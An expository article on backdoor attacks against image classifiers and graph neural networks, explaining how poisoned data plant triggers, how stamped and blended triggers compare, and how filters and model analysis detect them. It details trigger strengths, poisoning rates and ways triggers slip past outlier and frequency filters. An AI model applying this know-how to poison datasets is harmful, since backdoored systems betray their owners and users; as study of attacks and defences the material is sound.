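# How Detectable Are Backdoor Triggers Blended into Images and Triggers Injected into Graphs as New Nodes?

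## Backdoors, images, graphs and what it means to detect a trigger

A backdoor attack teaches a machine-learning model a hidden association between a pattern, called the trigger, and an answer the attacker chooses, called the target label. The model works as its owner expects on ordinary inputs but gives the target label for any input that carries the trigger. The term comes from older computer security, where a backdoor is planted code that lets in anyone who knows a secret password. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes the equivalent for face recognition, where a system that opens a door for employees also opens it for a stranger wearing a certain pair of glasses, because it identifies anyone wearing them as one particular employee.

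Most backdoor research is on image classifiers. A smaller and newer body of work is on graph neural networks. These models classify items, such as papers in a citation network or accounts in a payment system, partly by what the items link to.

### How poisoned data plant a backdoor

The most common method is data poisoning, in which the attacker alters a small part of the training data and the model's owner does the training. *Graph Neural Backdoor* (Yang, Li and Li, 2024) divides the attack into poisoning, training and activation. Suppose the target label is "ship". The attacker adds the trigger to a few training pictures of other things and changes their labels to "ship". The owner, who may have downloaded the dataset, trains a model on all of it in the normal way. Later the attacker adds the trigger to a new picture, such as one of a dog, and the model labels it "ship".

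This works because the trigger is the only thing the relabelled pictures reliably share. Everything else in them points to other classes, so training, which adjusts the model until it reproduces the labels, pushes it to rely on the trigger. The model still learns the ordinary task from the untouched pictures, which vastly outnumber the poisoned ones. In a face dataset of about 600,000 images, Chen and colleagues needed only around 50 poisoned ones, fewer than one in ten thousand, for a trigger that worked more than 90% of the time. Five were enough when the backdoor only had to respond to near-copies of a single photograph.

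Researchers describe the outcome with two numbers. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger-carrying test inputs that the model assigns to the target label. Suppose a classifier gets 940 of 1,000 clean test pictures right, so its clean accuracy is 94%. The tester then adds the trigger to 200 pictures that do not show ships, and the model labels 184 of them "ship", which gives an ASR of 92%. If a model trained on unpoisoned data also scores about 94% on the clean pictures, the owner's routine tests won't reveal the backdoor. In one experiment in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a model had a clean accuracy of 84.9% with or without the backdoor, while the attack succeeded on 92.3% of the test items that carried the trigger. Ordinary performance figures don't reveal a backdoor,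 but, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) points out, they usually do reveal cruder poisoning, which damages a model across the board.

A low ASR does not necessarily show that the trigger works, because a model that ignores the trigger will still assign some inputs to the target label. With three classes, that could be a third of the inputs if the tester has not excluded those that already belong to the target class.

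ASR is also an indirect measure of detection. If it drops from 90% to almost nothing after a defender runs a filter, the filter must have removed or broken the triggers. But ASR doesn't measure how many clean items the filter also removed. Clean accuracy reflects that loss only roughly, because a model can lose a fair amount of ordinary training data without getting noticeably worse.

### Pixels, nodes and links

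A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers. A colour picture H pixels high and W pixels wide has H × W × 3 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and each value runs from 0 to 255. Even a 32 by 32 picture has 3,072 values. The scale is fine enough that people don't notice small changes. Chen and colleagues shifted every value in a photograph by a random amount of up to 5, and the resulting pictures look the same to a person, though each is a different input to the model.

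A graph consists of nodes and the links between them. In the graphs discussed here, each node also has a feature vector, a list of numbers describing it. The standard small example is Cora, a citation network used for testing in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016). Its 2,708 nodes are scientific papers and its 5,429 links are citations. Each paper has 1,433 features, one for each word in a fixed dictionary, set to 1 if the paper contains the word and 0 if not. Other datasets use finer values. In PubMed, a larger citation network, the features are word weights that can take any size.

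The task on such a graph is usually node classification. Every Cora paper belongs to one of seven research areas, but the model is given the area of only 20 papers from each, 140 in all, and predicts the rest from the words and the citations. Companies and researchers use the same set-up to sort customers by type or proteins by function.

What makes a graph neural network different from an image classifier is message passing, the step in which it updates a node by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. Kipf and Welling's version, the graph convolution, is the one that recurs most often in the backdoor literature. For a node i it computes

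x′_i = W · Σ_j x_j / sqrt(d_i d_j)

The sum runs over node i and every node j linked to it. x_j is the feature vector of node j, and d_j is the number of links j has, plus one because j counts as its own neighbour. W is a matrix of weights that training adjusts. The network then applies a simple function to the result, typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose paper A has links to two others, B and C. B has no other links, while C has seven in total. Then d_A = 3, d_B = 2 and d_C = 8. In the sum for A, A's own features have weight 1/sqrt(3 × 3), or 0.33, B's have 1/sqrt(3 × 2), or 0.41, and C's have 1/sqrt(3 × 8), or 0.20. B's weight is twice C's, and larger than A's own. If the word "neural" occurs in B and C but not in A, the sum has 0.61 for that word, where A's own features have 0. Kipf and Welling's standard model applies this step twice, so a node also receives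 information from its neighbours' neighbours.

A node's classification therefore depends on data outside the node, and an attacker can exploit this. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) showed that someone who controls a few nodes can change the model's prediction for a target node, called the victim node, without modifying it. Images have no close equivalent, because an ordinary image classifier uses only the pixels of the image it is classifying.

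### Three meanings of "detectable"

The literature uses "detect" loosely. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a survey of mostly image attacks, defines a "perceivable risk" that equals 1 if a human or a machine can detect a poisoned item and 0 otherwise. This definition combines three kinds of detection. A person may notice the trigger by looking, a statistical filter may flag the poisoned item in the raw data before any classifier has learned from it, or an analysis of the trained model may expose the backdoor. A trigger can evade one kind and not another, so a claim that it is "unnoticeable" means little until the reader knows which kind the author meant.

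The oldest standard for images is whether a person notices the trigger, which is easy to test by putting the clean and altered pictures side by side. Even if the trigger is invisible, a person can spot a poisoned picture by its wrong label, such as a dog marked "ship". Some attackers avoid this by poisoning only pictures that already belong to the target class, which makes the attack harder to carry out.

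The standard mostly fails for graphs. Zügner and colleagues point out that nobody can inspect a large graph by eye, and that its structure allows no tiny changes because a link is either there or not. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, add that whether two graphs "look similar" is vague and subjective. So graph researchers measure noticeability with numbers, and when they call a trigger unnoticeable, they nearly always mean that some algorithm failed to detect it.

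How well a statistical filter on the raw data works depends on the statistic. A common choice in graph research is to compare the whole graph before and after the attack, for instance by testing whether the distribution of links per node has shifted. Jo and colleagues tested four such measures on Cora against attacks that add false links. They let the attacker generate four times as many candidate links as needed and keep the ones that disturbed the measure least. The noticeability scores fell by 64% to 100%, while the attacks lost at most two percentage points of their effect. In another test, the scores stayed near zero until the false links amounted to between 5% (about 270 links on Cora) and 12% of the original ones.

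Those attacks aim to lower a model's accuracy and plant no backdoor, but backdoor defenders face the same difficulty. A few dozen bad items barely change a statistic that describes the whole graph. A defender who downloads a poisoned dataset also has no clean original to compare it with. Scoring each node or picture separately avoids both problems, which is why the filters that matter most for backdoors work this way.

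*Analysis of the trained model.* The defender looks for traces that the backdoor has left in the model. One approach tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for a pattern that would send almost any input to a single class. Another runs the training data through the model and examines its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Poisoned items may form their own cluster in these activations even if their pixels look unremarkable. NIST classifies the activation method as a way of cleaning the training data, which fairly describes its purpose. But for comparing how visible triggers are in themselves, it belongs with model analysis because, unlike a filter on raw pixels or raw node features, it needs a model already trained on the poisoned data.

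### Before training and in use

*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, sorts defences by whether they apply before training, during it, after it, or at inference, when the finished model is handling new inputs. For filters, the important distinction is between those applied before training and those applied at inference.

Filtering before training is meant to keep the model from learning the association. It can miss some poisoned examples, but the face-recognition figures suggest that missing even a few dozen could be too many. Filtering in use is meant to stop triggers from reaching a model that may already have a backdoor, and each trigger it misses is one successful attack.

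Which of these options a defender has depends on what the defender controls. Li and colleagues describe the usual cases. Someone who trains a model on a downloaded dataset can inspect the data, the training, the model and the incoming inputs. Someone who pays an outside platform to train the model cannot control the data the platform actually used, but can examine and alter the returned model. Someone who only queries another company's model through an interface can do little more than screen the inputs.

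Some experiments combine the two kinds of filtering. Zhang and colleagues set aside 20% of a graph's nodes for testing. They fit a filter to the poisoned training graph and delete the nodes it scores as most abnormal before they train the classifier. Then they freeze the filter and apply the same cut-off to the test nodes and the triggers attached to them. This is a sensible defence, and realistic for an owner who controls the whole process. But when the ASR falls to zero, we can't tell from that figure alone whether the backdoor never formed or whether it formed but the filter blocked every trigger at test time.

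### Outlier detection

These filters mostly rely on outlier detection, which flags the data points that differ most from the rest of a dataset. The defender needs no known examples of the attack, but the method works only to the extent that poisoned items are rare and look different from the other data.

Many outlier detectors score items by reconstruction error. The defender trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each item into a much shorter code and then rebuilds the item from that code. The code is too short to store everything, so the network learns mainly the most common patterns and rebuilds typical items well but unusual ones badly. *A Survey of Graph-based Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Distributed Systems* (2022) describes the resulting error as a measure of deviation from normal data.

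Suppose an ordinary node has the features (1, 0, 1) and the network returns (0.9, 0.1, 0.8). Its error, the sum of the squared differences, is 0.06. For a strange node with the features (5, 5, 0), the network returns (1.5, 1, 0.5), an error of 28.5, because the training data contained hardly anything like it. The network rebuilds pixels for images, but for graphs it usually rebuilds the features, the links or both, so a node can stand out by its content or its connections.

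The defender then has to choose a cutoff, often by removing a fixed share of the data. A filter set to discard the most suspicious 3% of 10,000 items discards 300, whether the attacker planted 300, 30 or none. Clean datasets also contain unusual items, so the filter removes some harmless ones. It also keeps any poisoned item with an ordinary score.

The score has other weaknesses. If the autoencoder learns to rebuild the anomalies too, their error falls and the filter finds fewer of them. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues more generally that rebuilding data is a generic objective, not designed for finding anomalies. It adds that graph methods of this kind need the full table of features and links as input, which can make them impossible to run on large graphs.

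Zhang and colleagues argue that image triggers usually stay close to clean inputs, while attackers on graphs create new samples that can easily be outliers. If they are right, an added node should be easier to filter out than an altered image. How far does the evidence support this, and does the difference remain when attackers imitate clean nodes or add no nodes?

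## How image triggers are stamped on or blended into pixels

An attacker can put a trigger into a picture by replacing some of its pixels or by blending a second image into them. Backdoor papers usually cite *BadNets* for replacing pixels, Chen and colleagues for blending, and the survey by Li and colleagues for a classification of later attacks. *BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026), a paper on attacking graph classifiers, describes BadNets as introducing visible triggers and blending as a later step towards triggers that people can hardly see. This history is roughly accurate, although blending alone does not make a trigger invisible. Visibility depends on the pattern and on how strongly the attacker blends it in, and attackers often use a stronger blend at test time than in training.

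### Stamping a patch

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who pays an outside company to train a network. The user specifies the architecture, receives the trained weights and checks their accuracy on data the company has never had. A dishonest company poisons the training set by adding copies of some training images, stamped with the trigger and relabelled. The company also controls the training settings. Gu and colleagues changed these in some runs because the training error would not otherwise settle, so not all of their results come from poisoned data alone.

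Gu and colleagues' simplest experiment used MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. They had checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident. A defender who checked that corner would therefore find every poisoned image.

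They ran the single-pixel attack on all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one, for example making the network read a marked 1 as a 5. The ASR was at least 99.91% for every pair. The longer 2019 journal version, *BadNets* by Gu, Liu and colleagues, reports an error of 0.45% to 0.67% on clean digits, against 0.5% for a network trained without poisoned pictures. In a more complicated version of the attack, the trigger raised every digit by one, so that a marked 3 was read as a 4, and this failed on 0.56% of marked digits. The attack worked when poisoned pictures made up 10% of the training data, the smallest share they report.

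The second experiment was closer to a real danger. Gu and colleagues trained a network to find traffic signs in 8,612 American road pictures and sort them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, about the size of a Post-it note, near the bottom of the sign. They pasted it in digitally and scaled it to the sign. The backdoored networks then labelled stop signs with the trigger as speed limits:

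| Trigger | Stop signs labelled as speed limits | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | – | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Gu and colleagues call the average clean accuracy comparable to the honest network's, which is fair for the square and the flower. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs falls by 12 percentage points, a loss the average doesn't show. An owner who checked each class separately and knew what accuracy to expect might well notice the drop.

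A visible patch also covers part of the picture. In a variant where the trigger was meant to cause any wrong answer, the yellow square reduced the accuracy of a network without a backdoor from 90.0% to 82.0%. The backdoored network's accuracy on the same marked signs was 1.3%, so covering part of the sign explains only a small part of the drop.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. Although this was a single photograph, it showed that a network trained on digitally pasted squares can respond to a paper one. The backdoor also partly survived when they retrained the network's last layers on clean Swedish signs. The trigger still lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop of only 2.5 points in a network without the backdoor that was retrained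 the same way.

### Blending a pattern into the whole picture

Chen and colleagues gave the attacker much less power. Their attacker doesn't know the model, can't see the other training data and has no say in the training. All the attacker can do is slip a small number of pictures into the dataset, where someone may look at them, so the trigger should be hard to notice. Their solution was to average the trigger image k with an ordinary image x of the same size:

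x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

α is the blend ratio, from 0 to 1, and the formula applies separately to every colour value of every pixel. Suppose a value is 120 in the photograph and 200 at the same place in the trigger image. With α = 0.1, the blended value is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 120 = 128. With α = 0.02, it is 4 + 117.6 = 121.6, which becomes 122 in an ordinary image file. Stamping the trigger would instead set the value to 200.

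The blending formula can be written as x′ = x + α(k − x), where x is a pixel's value in the photograph, k is the trigger's value at that pixel, and α is the blend ratio. Each pixel changes by a fixed fraction of the difference between the two images, so the change can never exceed 255α. If the trigger's value is 200 and the blend ratio is 0.1, a pixel with a value of 200 stays the same, while a dark pixel with a value of 20 rises by 18. A pale trigger therefore shows up most against a dark background.

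Blending changes the entire picture, which an attacker standing in front of a camera cannot do. For that case Chen and colleagues restricted the trigger to an accessory such as a pair of glasses. The trigger image is then opaque where the glasses are and transparent everywhere else. Their most general formula, for what they call blended accessory injection, is:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x, where the trigger image is opaque

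x′ = x, where it is transparent

If no part of the trigger image is transparent, this is ordinary blending. If α = 1, the glasses completely replace the pixels beneath them, which is what Chen and colleagues call accessory injection. Stamping a patch is the same operation. The BadNets corner pixel, for example, is a trigger image with one opaque pixel and a blend ratio of 1. Stamping and blending are thus two settings of one formula, and the attacker chooses how much of the picture to change and how strongly:

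| Trigger | Pixels changed | Blend ratio | Result for x = 120, k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very faint blend | All | 0.02 | 121.6 |
| Faint blend | All | 0.1 | 128 |
| Blended accessory, in training | Glasses only | 0.2 | 136 |
| Accessory or stamped patch | Glasses or patch only | 1 | 200 |

### The face-recognition experiment

Chen and colleagues tested these triggers on about 600,000 face pictures of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. They trained a face-recognition network called DeepID from scratch and kept ten pictures of each person for testing. They counted a prediction only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85, which is a stricter standard than usual for measuring success rates. The trigger was either a cartoon of Hello Kitty or an image of noise whose pixel values were random numbers from 0 to 255.

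Most of the comparisons below use 115 poisoned pictures, about one in 5,000 of the pictures in the dataset. All 115 were labeled with the same person's name, and the average person in the dataset had fewer than 500 pictures. If the target had an average number of pictures, about a fifth of those under that name would be poisoned, which helps to explain why 115 were enough.

| Pattern | Blend ratio in training | Poisoned pictures | ASR at test ratio 0.1 | ASR at test ratio 0.2 | ASR at test ratio 0.5 | Clean accuracy |
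|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 37.26% | 83.00% | – | 97.26% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 92.96% | 99.89% | – | 97.13% |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 24.20% | 75.44% | – | 97.73% |
| Noise | 0.1 | 115 | 3.38% | 38.48% | 68.88% | 97.81% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% | 97.82% |
| Noise | 0.2 | 577 | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% | 97.73% |

A network trained on clean data had an accuracy of 97.83%. The noise trigger hardly changed that, and the cartoon trigger lowered it by about half a percentage point, too little to make an owner suspicious. Adding more poisoned pictures raised the attack success rate in nearly every setting.

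The cartoon worked at much lower blend ratios than the noise. With 115 pictures, a cartoon mixed in at 0.02 in training and 0.2 at test had an ASR of 83.00%. The noise needed 0.2 in training and 0.5 at test to reach 97.43%. But at a ratio of 0.2, the cartoon is clearly visible as a kind of watermark, while the noise in the same photograph is hard to notice, so a trigger that works at a lower ratio is not necessarily harder to see. The cartoon is probably easier to see because it has outlines and large areas of one colour, which the eye picks out even when they are faint. Random noise has no shapes and looks more like the grain of a poor camera.

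Chen and colleagues based this comparison on example pictures and did not test it on observers, but later researchers have run such tests. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), the experimenters told 20 participants what backdoor triggers tend to look like, then showed them groups of five pictures and asked which one was poisoned. The participants did no better than random guessing, which would be wrong 80% of the time. The result applies to that paper's own trigger and not to blended noise, but testing observers is a much better way to judge whether a trigger is invisible than showing a pair of pictures in a figure.

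The choice of model also matters. Chen and colleagues repeated the attack on VGG-Face. They kept its first 37 layers, which other researchers had trained on clean faces, and retrained only the last layer on the poisoned data. The cartoon now needed 1,154 poisoned pictures to reach an ASR of 92.70%, while the noise needed only 11 to reach 99.86%. Reusing layers trained on clean data therefore does not reliably prevent the attack, and here it helped the trigger that is harder to see.

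### Faint in training, strong at test

People and filters can examine the poisoned training images with no time limit, so the attacker wants the trigger in them to be faint. At test time, the attacker may need to fool the system only once and can use a stronger trigger. Chen and colleagues therefore used separate blend ratios for training and testing.

This works because the network learns to recognise the trigger at strengths other than the exact one it saw. A very simple classifier shows why. It scores each picture by adding up its pixel values with certain weights, and chooses the target label if the score is above zero. The score of a blended picture is then α times the score of the trigger image plus (1 − α) times the score of the face. If training has given the trigger image a score of 200 and a typical face scores −3, the total at a blend ratio of 0.02 is 4 − 2.94 = 1.06, just above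 zero. At 0.2 it is 40 − 2.4 = 37.6. A face that scores −10 would resist the trigger at 0.02, with a total of −5.8, but not at 0.2, where the total is 32. A higher blend ratio strengthens the evidence for the target label and also weakens the evidence for the right one.

Measurements on real networks follow the same pattern, although these networks are not weighted sums. In every row of the table, the ASR rises with the test ratio. With the noise trigger, for example, a network trained on 115 pictures at a ratio of 0.1 responded to only 3.38% of test pictures at that ratio, but to 68.88% at a ratio of 0.5. When Chen and colleagues gave their backdoored networks the trigger image alone, which amounts to a blend ratio of 1, the networks always chose the target label.

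It is less clear how faint the trigger should be in training. With 115 cartoon pictures, a training ratio of 0.02 gave a higher ASR than 0.05 (83.00% against 75.44% at a test ratio of 0.2). With 230 pictures, 0.02 gave the lower ASR (91.79% against 95.70%). A trigger that is too faint would presumably be lost among the ordinary variation between faces, but the experiment did not test a cartoon trigger that faint.

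One attack can therefore have two triggers of very different strength. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, compared ten image attacks and found that several of the newer ones also use a weaker trigger in training than at test. They point out that the trigger's apparent size depends on which version the evaluator measures. A filter that cleans training data has to detect the weaker version, while one that screens incoming images has to detect the stronger one.

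### What the glasses add

This difference is largest in the glasses experiments. Chen and colleagues blended the glasses into the training pictures at a ratio of 0.2, which makes them hard to see, and used fully opaque glasses at test time. An outlier filter they tried removed none of these blended training pictures. The attacker doesn't have to edit a picture at test time, because wearing the glasses is enough.

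With medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned pictures gave an ASR above 90%. Glasses with a thin black frame were much less effective. Large thin-framed glasses reached only 7.25% with 57 pictures, and medium ones 22.13% with 115. All the glasses tested passed 90% with 577 pictures. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses work better because they cover more of the area around the eyes, which gives the network more to learn from. So an attacker using a small trigger needs more poisoned pictures, at least when the trigger is also faint. The thin frames needed about ten times as many as the sunglasses, and each extra picture gives the defender another chance to find one.

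Chen and colleagues then tried real glasses. They photographed five friends from five angles in each of two pairs, sunglasses and reading glasses, for 50 photographs in all. To test one person, they poisoned the training data with the 20 photographs of the other four in the same glasses, plus up to 180 digitally edited pictures, so the network had never seen the test person in the glasses. They found that the attack needed both the real photographs and the edited ones.

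With 40 poisoned pictures, two of the five people fooled the system in every test photograph when wearing the sunglasses. The other three did not reach 100% even with 200. The reading glasses were less reliable, but with 80 poisoned pictures every person succeeded from at least one angle, and an intruder may need only one angle that works. Each person had only five test photographs per pair of glasses, so one photograph changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. A different pair of glasses never set off the backdoor, so the network had learned something more specific than "a person wearing glasses".

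### Visible, invisible and sample-specific

Both methods predate the survey by Li and colleagues, which classifies existing attacks by whether a person or a machine can detect the trigger, whether all the poisoned images contain the same trigger, and whether the attacker chose the pattern by hand or computed it. These criteria are independent, so an attack can have any combination of them.

They define a visible attack as one with a perceivable risk of 1 and an invisible attack as one with a perceivable risk of 0. They give BadNets as the standard visible attack and credit Chen and colleagues with being the first to call for invisibility. They also describe the attacker's task as minimizing a weighted sum of errors on clean pictures, failures on pictures with the trigger, and perceivable risk. For both BadNets and blending, the weight on perceivable risk is zero, so neither method searches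 for a trigger that nobody can see. The attacker picks the pattern and blend ratio by hand. Blending is called invisible because of its aim, but the trigger can still show in a particular picture, as Hello Kitty does at a ratio of 0.2.

Later attackers hid triggers in other ways. Some strictly limit how far any pixel may change. Others bend the picture slightly, add what looks like a reflection in a window, or hide the trigger in the picture's frequencies instead of its pixels. The survey also describes semantic triggers, which require no editing of the picture. For example, if an attacker relabels every training picture of a green car, any green car will then set off the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a newer survey, groups triggers more simply into patches, blends, semantic triggers and transformations of the whole picture. It adds that harder-to-see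 triggers often fail more easily when someone prints, photographs or heavily processes the picture.

Whether all poisoned pictures share a trigger is separate from whether the trigger is visible. Stamping and blending are both sample-agnostic, meaning every poisoned picture contains the same pattern. In blending, the change to each pixel depends on the photograph, but the pattern k stays the same. In a sample-specific attack, each picture has its own trigger. Sample-specific triggers can still be visible, as they were in the earliest such attack in the survey, which also required control over the training.

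*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an invisible version that needs only poisoned data. It uses steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside pictures. The attacker trains two networks together on clean pictures. An encoder takes a picture and a short string, such as the name of the target class, and produces a picture that should look the same but contains the string. A decoder tries to read the string back. The attacker then uses the trained encoder to poison training pictures, and later to add the trigger to test pictures. The hidden string is always the same, but the encoder writes it into each picture as different faint noise. The victim's classifier learns to associate the target label with whatever these noise patterns have in common.

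Li, Li and colleagues compared their attack with a stamp and a blend on 200 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, poisoning 10% of the training data in each case. Their attack had an ASR of 99.5%, against 99.7% for the stamp and 95.8% for the blend. When they added the noise made for one picture to another, the ASR fell to 23.3%, which shows that the triggers were specific to their pictures. But on a set of faces, the same swap still worked 98.1% of the time. They suggest that faces are so alike that a trigger made for one also works on another. Triggers whose pixels differ from picture to picture can therefore still act on the model almost like a single shared trigger.

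### How large is the change?

The same experiment shows that pixel measurements are poor predictors of what people see. The stamp was a 20-by-20-pixel white square with a line across it, and the blend was the same square mixed into the image at a ratio of 0.1. The table gives the largest change to any pixel value and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure in decibels that is higher when the average squared change is smaller.

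| Trigger on ImageNet | ASR | Largest change | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped square | 99.7% | 235.6 | 25.6 |
| Blended square | 95.8% | 23.4 | 45.8 |
| Sample-specific noise | 99.5% | 83.2 | 27.2 |

Blending at a ratio of 0.1 makes every change a tenth as large, so the largest one falls from about 236 to about 23 and the PSNR rises by 20 decibels. By both measures, the blended square is by far the best hidden. Yet Li, Li and colleagues report that it is still quite obvious to the eye, especially on a dark background, while their own pictures look natural despite much larger changes. Their conclusion favors their own method, and they too relied on example pictures. But it agrees with the earlier comparison of the cartoon and the noise, where a faint shape was also easier to see than stronger noise.

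The measurements can also rank triggers differently. If every value in a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is 120 and every value in the trigger image is 200, a stamp of 3 by 3 pixels changes 27 values by 80 each, while a blend at 0.1 changes all 3,072 values by 8 each. The stamp is much smaller by the sum of the changes, at 2,160 against 24,576, but the blend is ten times smaller by the largest single change. The two are nearly equal, at 416 and 443, by the ordinary distance between two points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Tajalli and colleagues found the same kind of conflict in real pictures, where measures that add up the changes can favour small patches, while the largest single change counts against them.

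A stamp is usually more effective than a blend at the same poisoning rate. Tajalli and colleagues still use BadNets, which stamps the trigger, and blending as standard tests. With only 0.3% of the training data poisoned, the stamp had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and the blend 94.8%. On Imagenette, which has larger pictures, the rates were 86.7% and 73.5%. At 5% poisoning, both attacks were close to 100% on both datasets.

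A small change to the pixels can still leave large traces in the trained model. In the comparison by Tajalli and colleagues, stamps and blends scored low to middling for changes to the picture but high inside the network, where pictures with the trigger formed separate groups and a few components reacted strongly to it. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) instead rates the BadNets stamp as easy to see but well integrated into the model, with blending somewhere in between. The two studies measure different things, as the second tracks how much information the network retains about poisoned and clean data during training. But both found that attacks which are hard to see in the picture can be conspicuous in the model.

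## How triggers in images are found

Besides asking whether people would notice their triggers, Chen and colleagues tested whether a simple program could find the poisoned pictures. They averaged the whole training set, pixel by pixel, and measured each picture's L2 distance (ordinary straight-line distance) from this mean picture. They then removed the 5% of pictures farthest from the mean, which they consider a high cutoff for a practical filter. The filter removed none of the poisoned pictures.

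The test covered two attacks, one whose poisoned pictures were near-copies of a single photograph with slight random noise, and one whose poisoned pictures were faces with glasses blended in at a ratio of 0.2. Chen and colleagues report no result for plain blending of a whole picture, so their experiment can't show that blended triggers in general escape such a filter.

The blending formula suggests that most would. If m is the mean picture, x the photograph, k the trigger image and α the blend ratio, then

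x′ − m = (1 − α)(x − m) + α(k − m)

Suppose the photograph is 100 units from the mean, the trigger image is 150 units away in a perpendicular direction, and α is 0.1. The blended picture is then sqrt(90² + 15²), or about 91 units from the mean, which is closer than the original photograph. At this α, blending would move the picture outwards only if the trigger image were more than four times as far from the mean as the photograph.

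Chen and colleagues also considered counting the pictures under each name, since an attacker adds many under the same name. This didn't help because the counts already varied widely in the clean dataset.

### Looking at frequencies

Triggers are much easier to find when the picture is described as a sum of wave patterns. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) does this with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. The patterns range from slow changes across the whole picture (low frequencies) to rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels (high frequencies). Colours in photographs mostly change gradually, so low frequencies dominate.

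A row of four pixels might have the values 100, 102, 104 and 106. To calculate the row's highest-frequency value, the DCT multiplies them by about 0.38, −0.92, 0.92 and −0.38 and adds the results, which gives −0.4. If a stamped trigger changes the third pixel to 200, the sum becomes 88. This change is obvious because the highest-frequency value of a smooth row is close to zero. In L2 distance, the same change could easily be lost among the ordinary differences between photographs.

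Zeng and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell clean pictures from altered ones by their DCT values. The defender makes the altered examples from clean pictures by adding white or coloured blocks, random noise, shadows, or a faint copy of another picture. The defender needs a clean dataset similar to the pictures to be screened, but no class labels or access to the model under attack. The detector can screen both training data and incoming pictures.

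They tested the detector on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces of public figures (PubFig). The stamp was a white square, and the blended trigger was an image of Hello Kitty. For comparison, they trained a similar detector on raw pixels. The last column below can be calculated from the reported accuracy because half the test pictures were clean.

| Dataset | Trigger | Found from raw pixels | Found from frequencies | Clean pictures wrongly flagged (frequencies) |
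|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Stamp | 1.4% | 90.5% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 30.9% | 96.3% | 2.3% |
| GTSRB | Stamp | 17.4% | 92.6% | 12.1% |
| GTSRB | Blend | 69.9% | 99.4% | 12.1% |
| PubFig | Stamp | 72.3% | 96.9% | 1.5% |
| PubFig | Blend | 91.8% | 100% | 1.4% |

The raw-pixel detector flagged about two thirds of the clean faces in PubFig, so its results there are worse than they first appear. The frequency detector found blended triggers more often than stamped ones on all three datasets, although blending is supposed to be the stealthier method.

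False alarms matter more when poisoned pictures are rare. If 500 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures contained the blend, these rates would mean about 480 correct detections and 1,140 false ones. This many false detections is acceptable for cleaning a training set, but less so for a service that rejects customers' pictures.

The test triggers were not in the detector's training data, but Zeng and colleagues chose the training examples to resemble the general methods of known attacks. One of the five alterations was a kind of blending. So the results show that the detector can recognise new triggers of familiar kinds, which is easier than recognising a new kind of attack.

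Detection also depends on having the right clean data. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 caught 96.2% of the traffic signs with blended triggers in GTSRB, but it also flagged over 60% of the clean ones. After Zeng and colleagues adjusted it with 100 clean traffic signs, its detection rate fell to 45.7% for the blended trigger but stayed above 95% for every other trigger. They attribute this drop to the large difference between CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. After the same kind of adjustment for a set of Chinese traffic signs, the detection rate for the blended trigger was 92.0%.

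They argue that blending adds high frequencies because it combines two unrelated pictures. This explanation is incomplete, because the DCT of a blend is the same weighted average of the two pictures' DCTs, so two smooth pictures produce a smooth blend. Much of the signal probably comes from the cartoon's sharp outlines, so a trigger without them should be harder to find.

Zeng and colleagues built a smooth trigger that had an attack success rate of 97.25% on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, and lowered clean accuracy by only about one percentage point. Extra training on a simpler smoothed trigger taught the detector to recognise only that pattern. Extra training on the strong smooth trigger worked better. The detector then reached 82.5% accuracy on that trigger and a detection rate of 89.4% on other smoothed triggers it had not seen. A defender who anticipates smooth triggers can therefore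 find many of them.

### Spectral signatures

The next two methods look for poisoned pictures inside a trained network. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start by training a classifier on the suspect data, backdoor included. They then run every training picture through it and record its representation, the list of numbers that a late layer of the network computes. For each class, they

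1. subtract the average representation of the class from each picture's representation;
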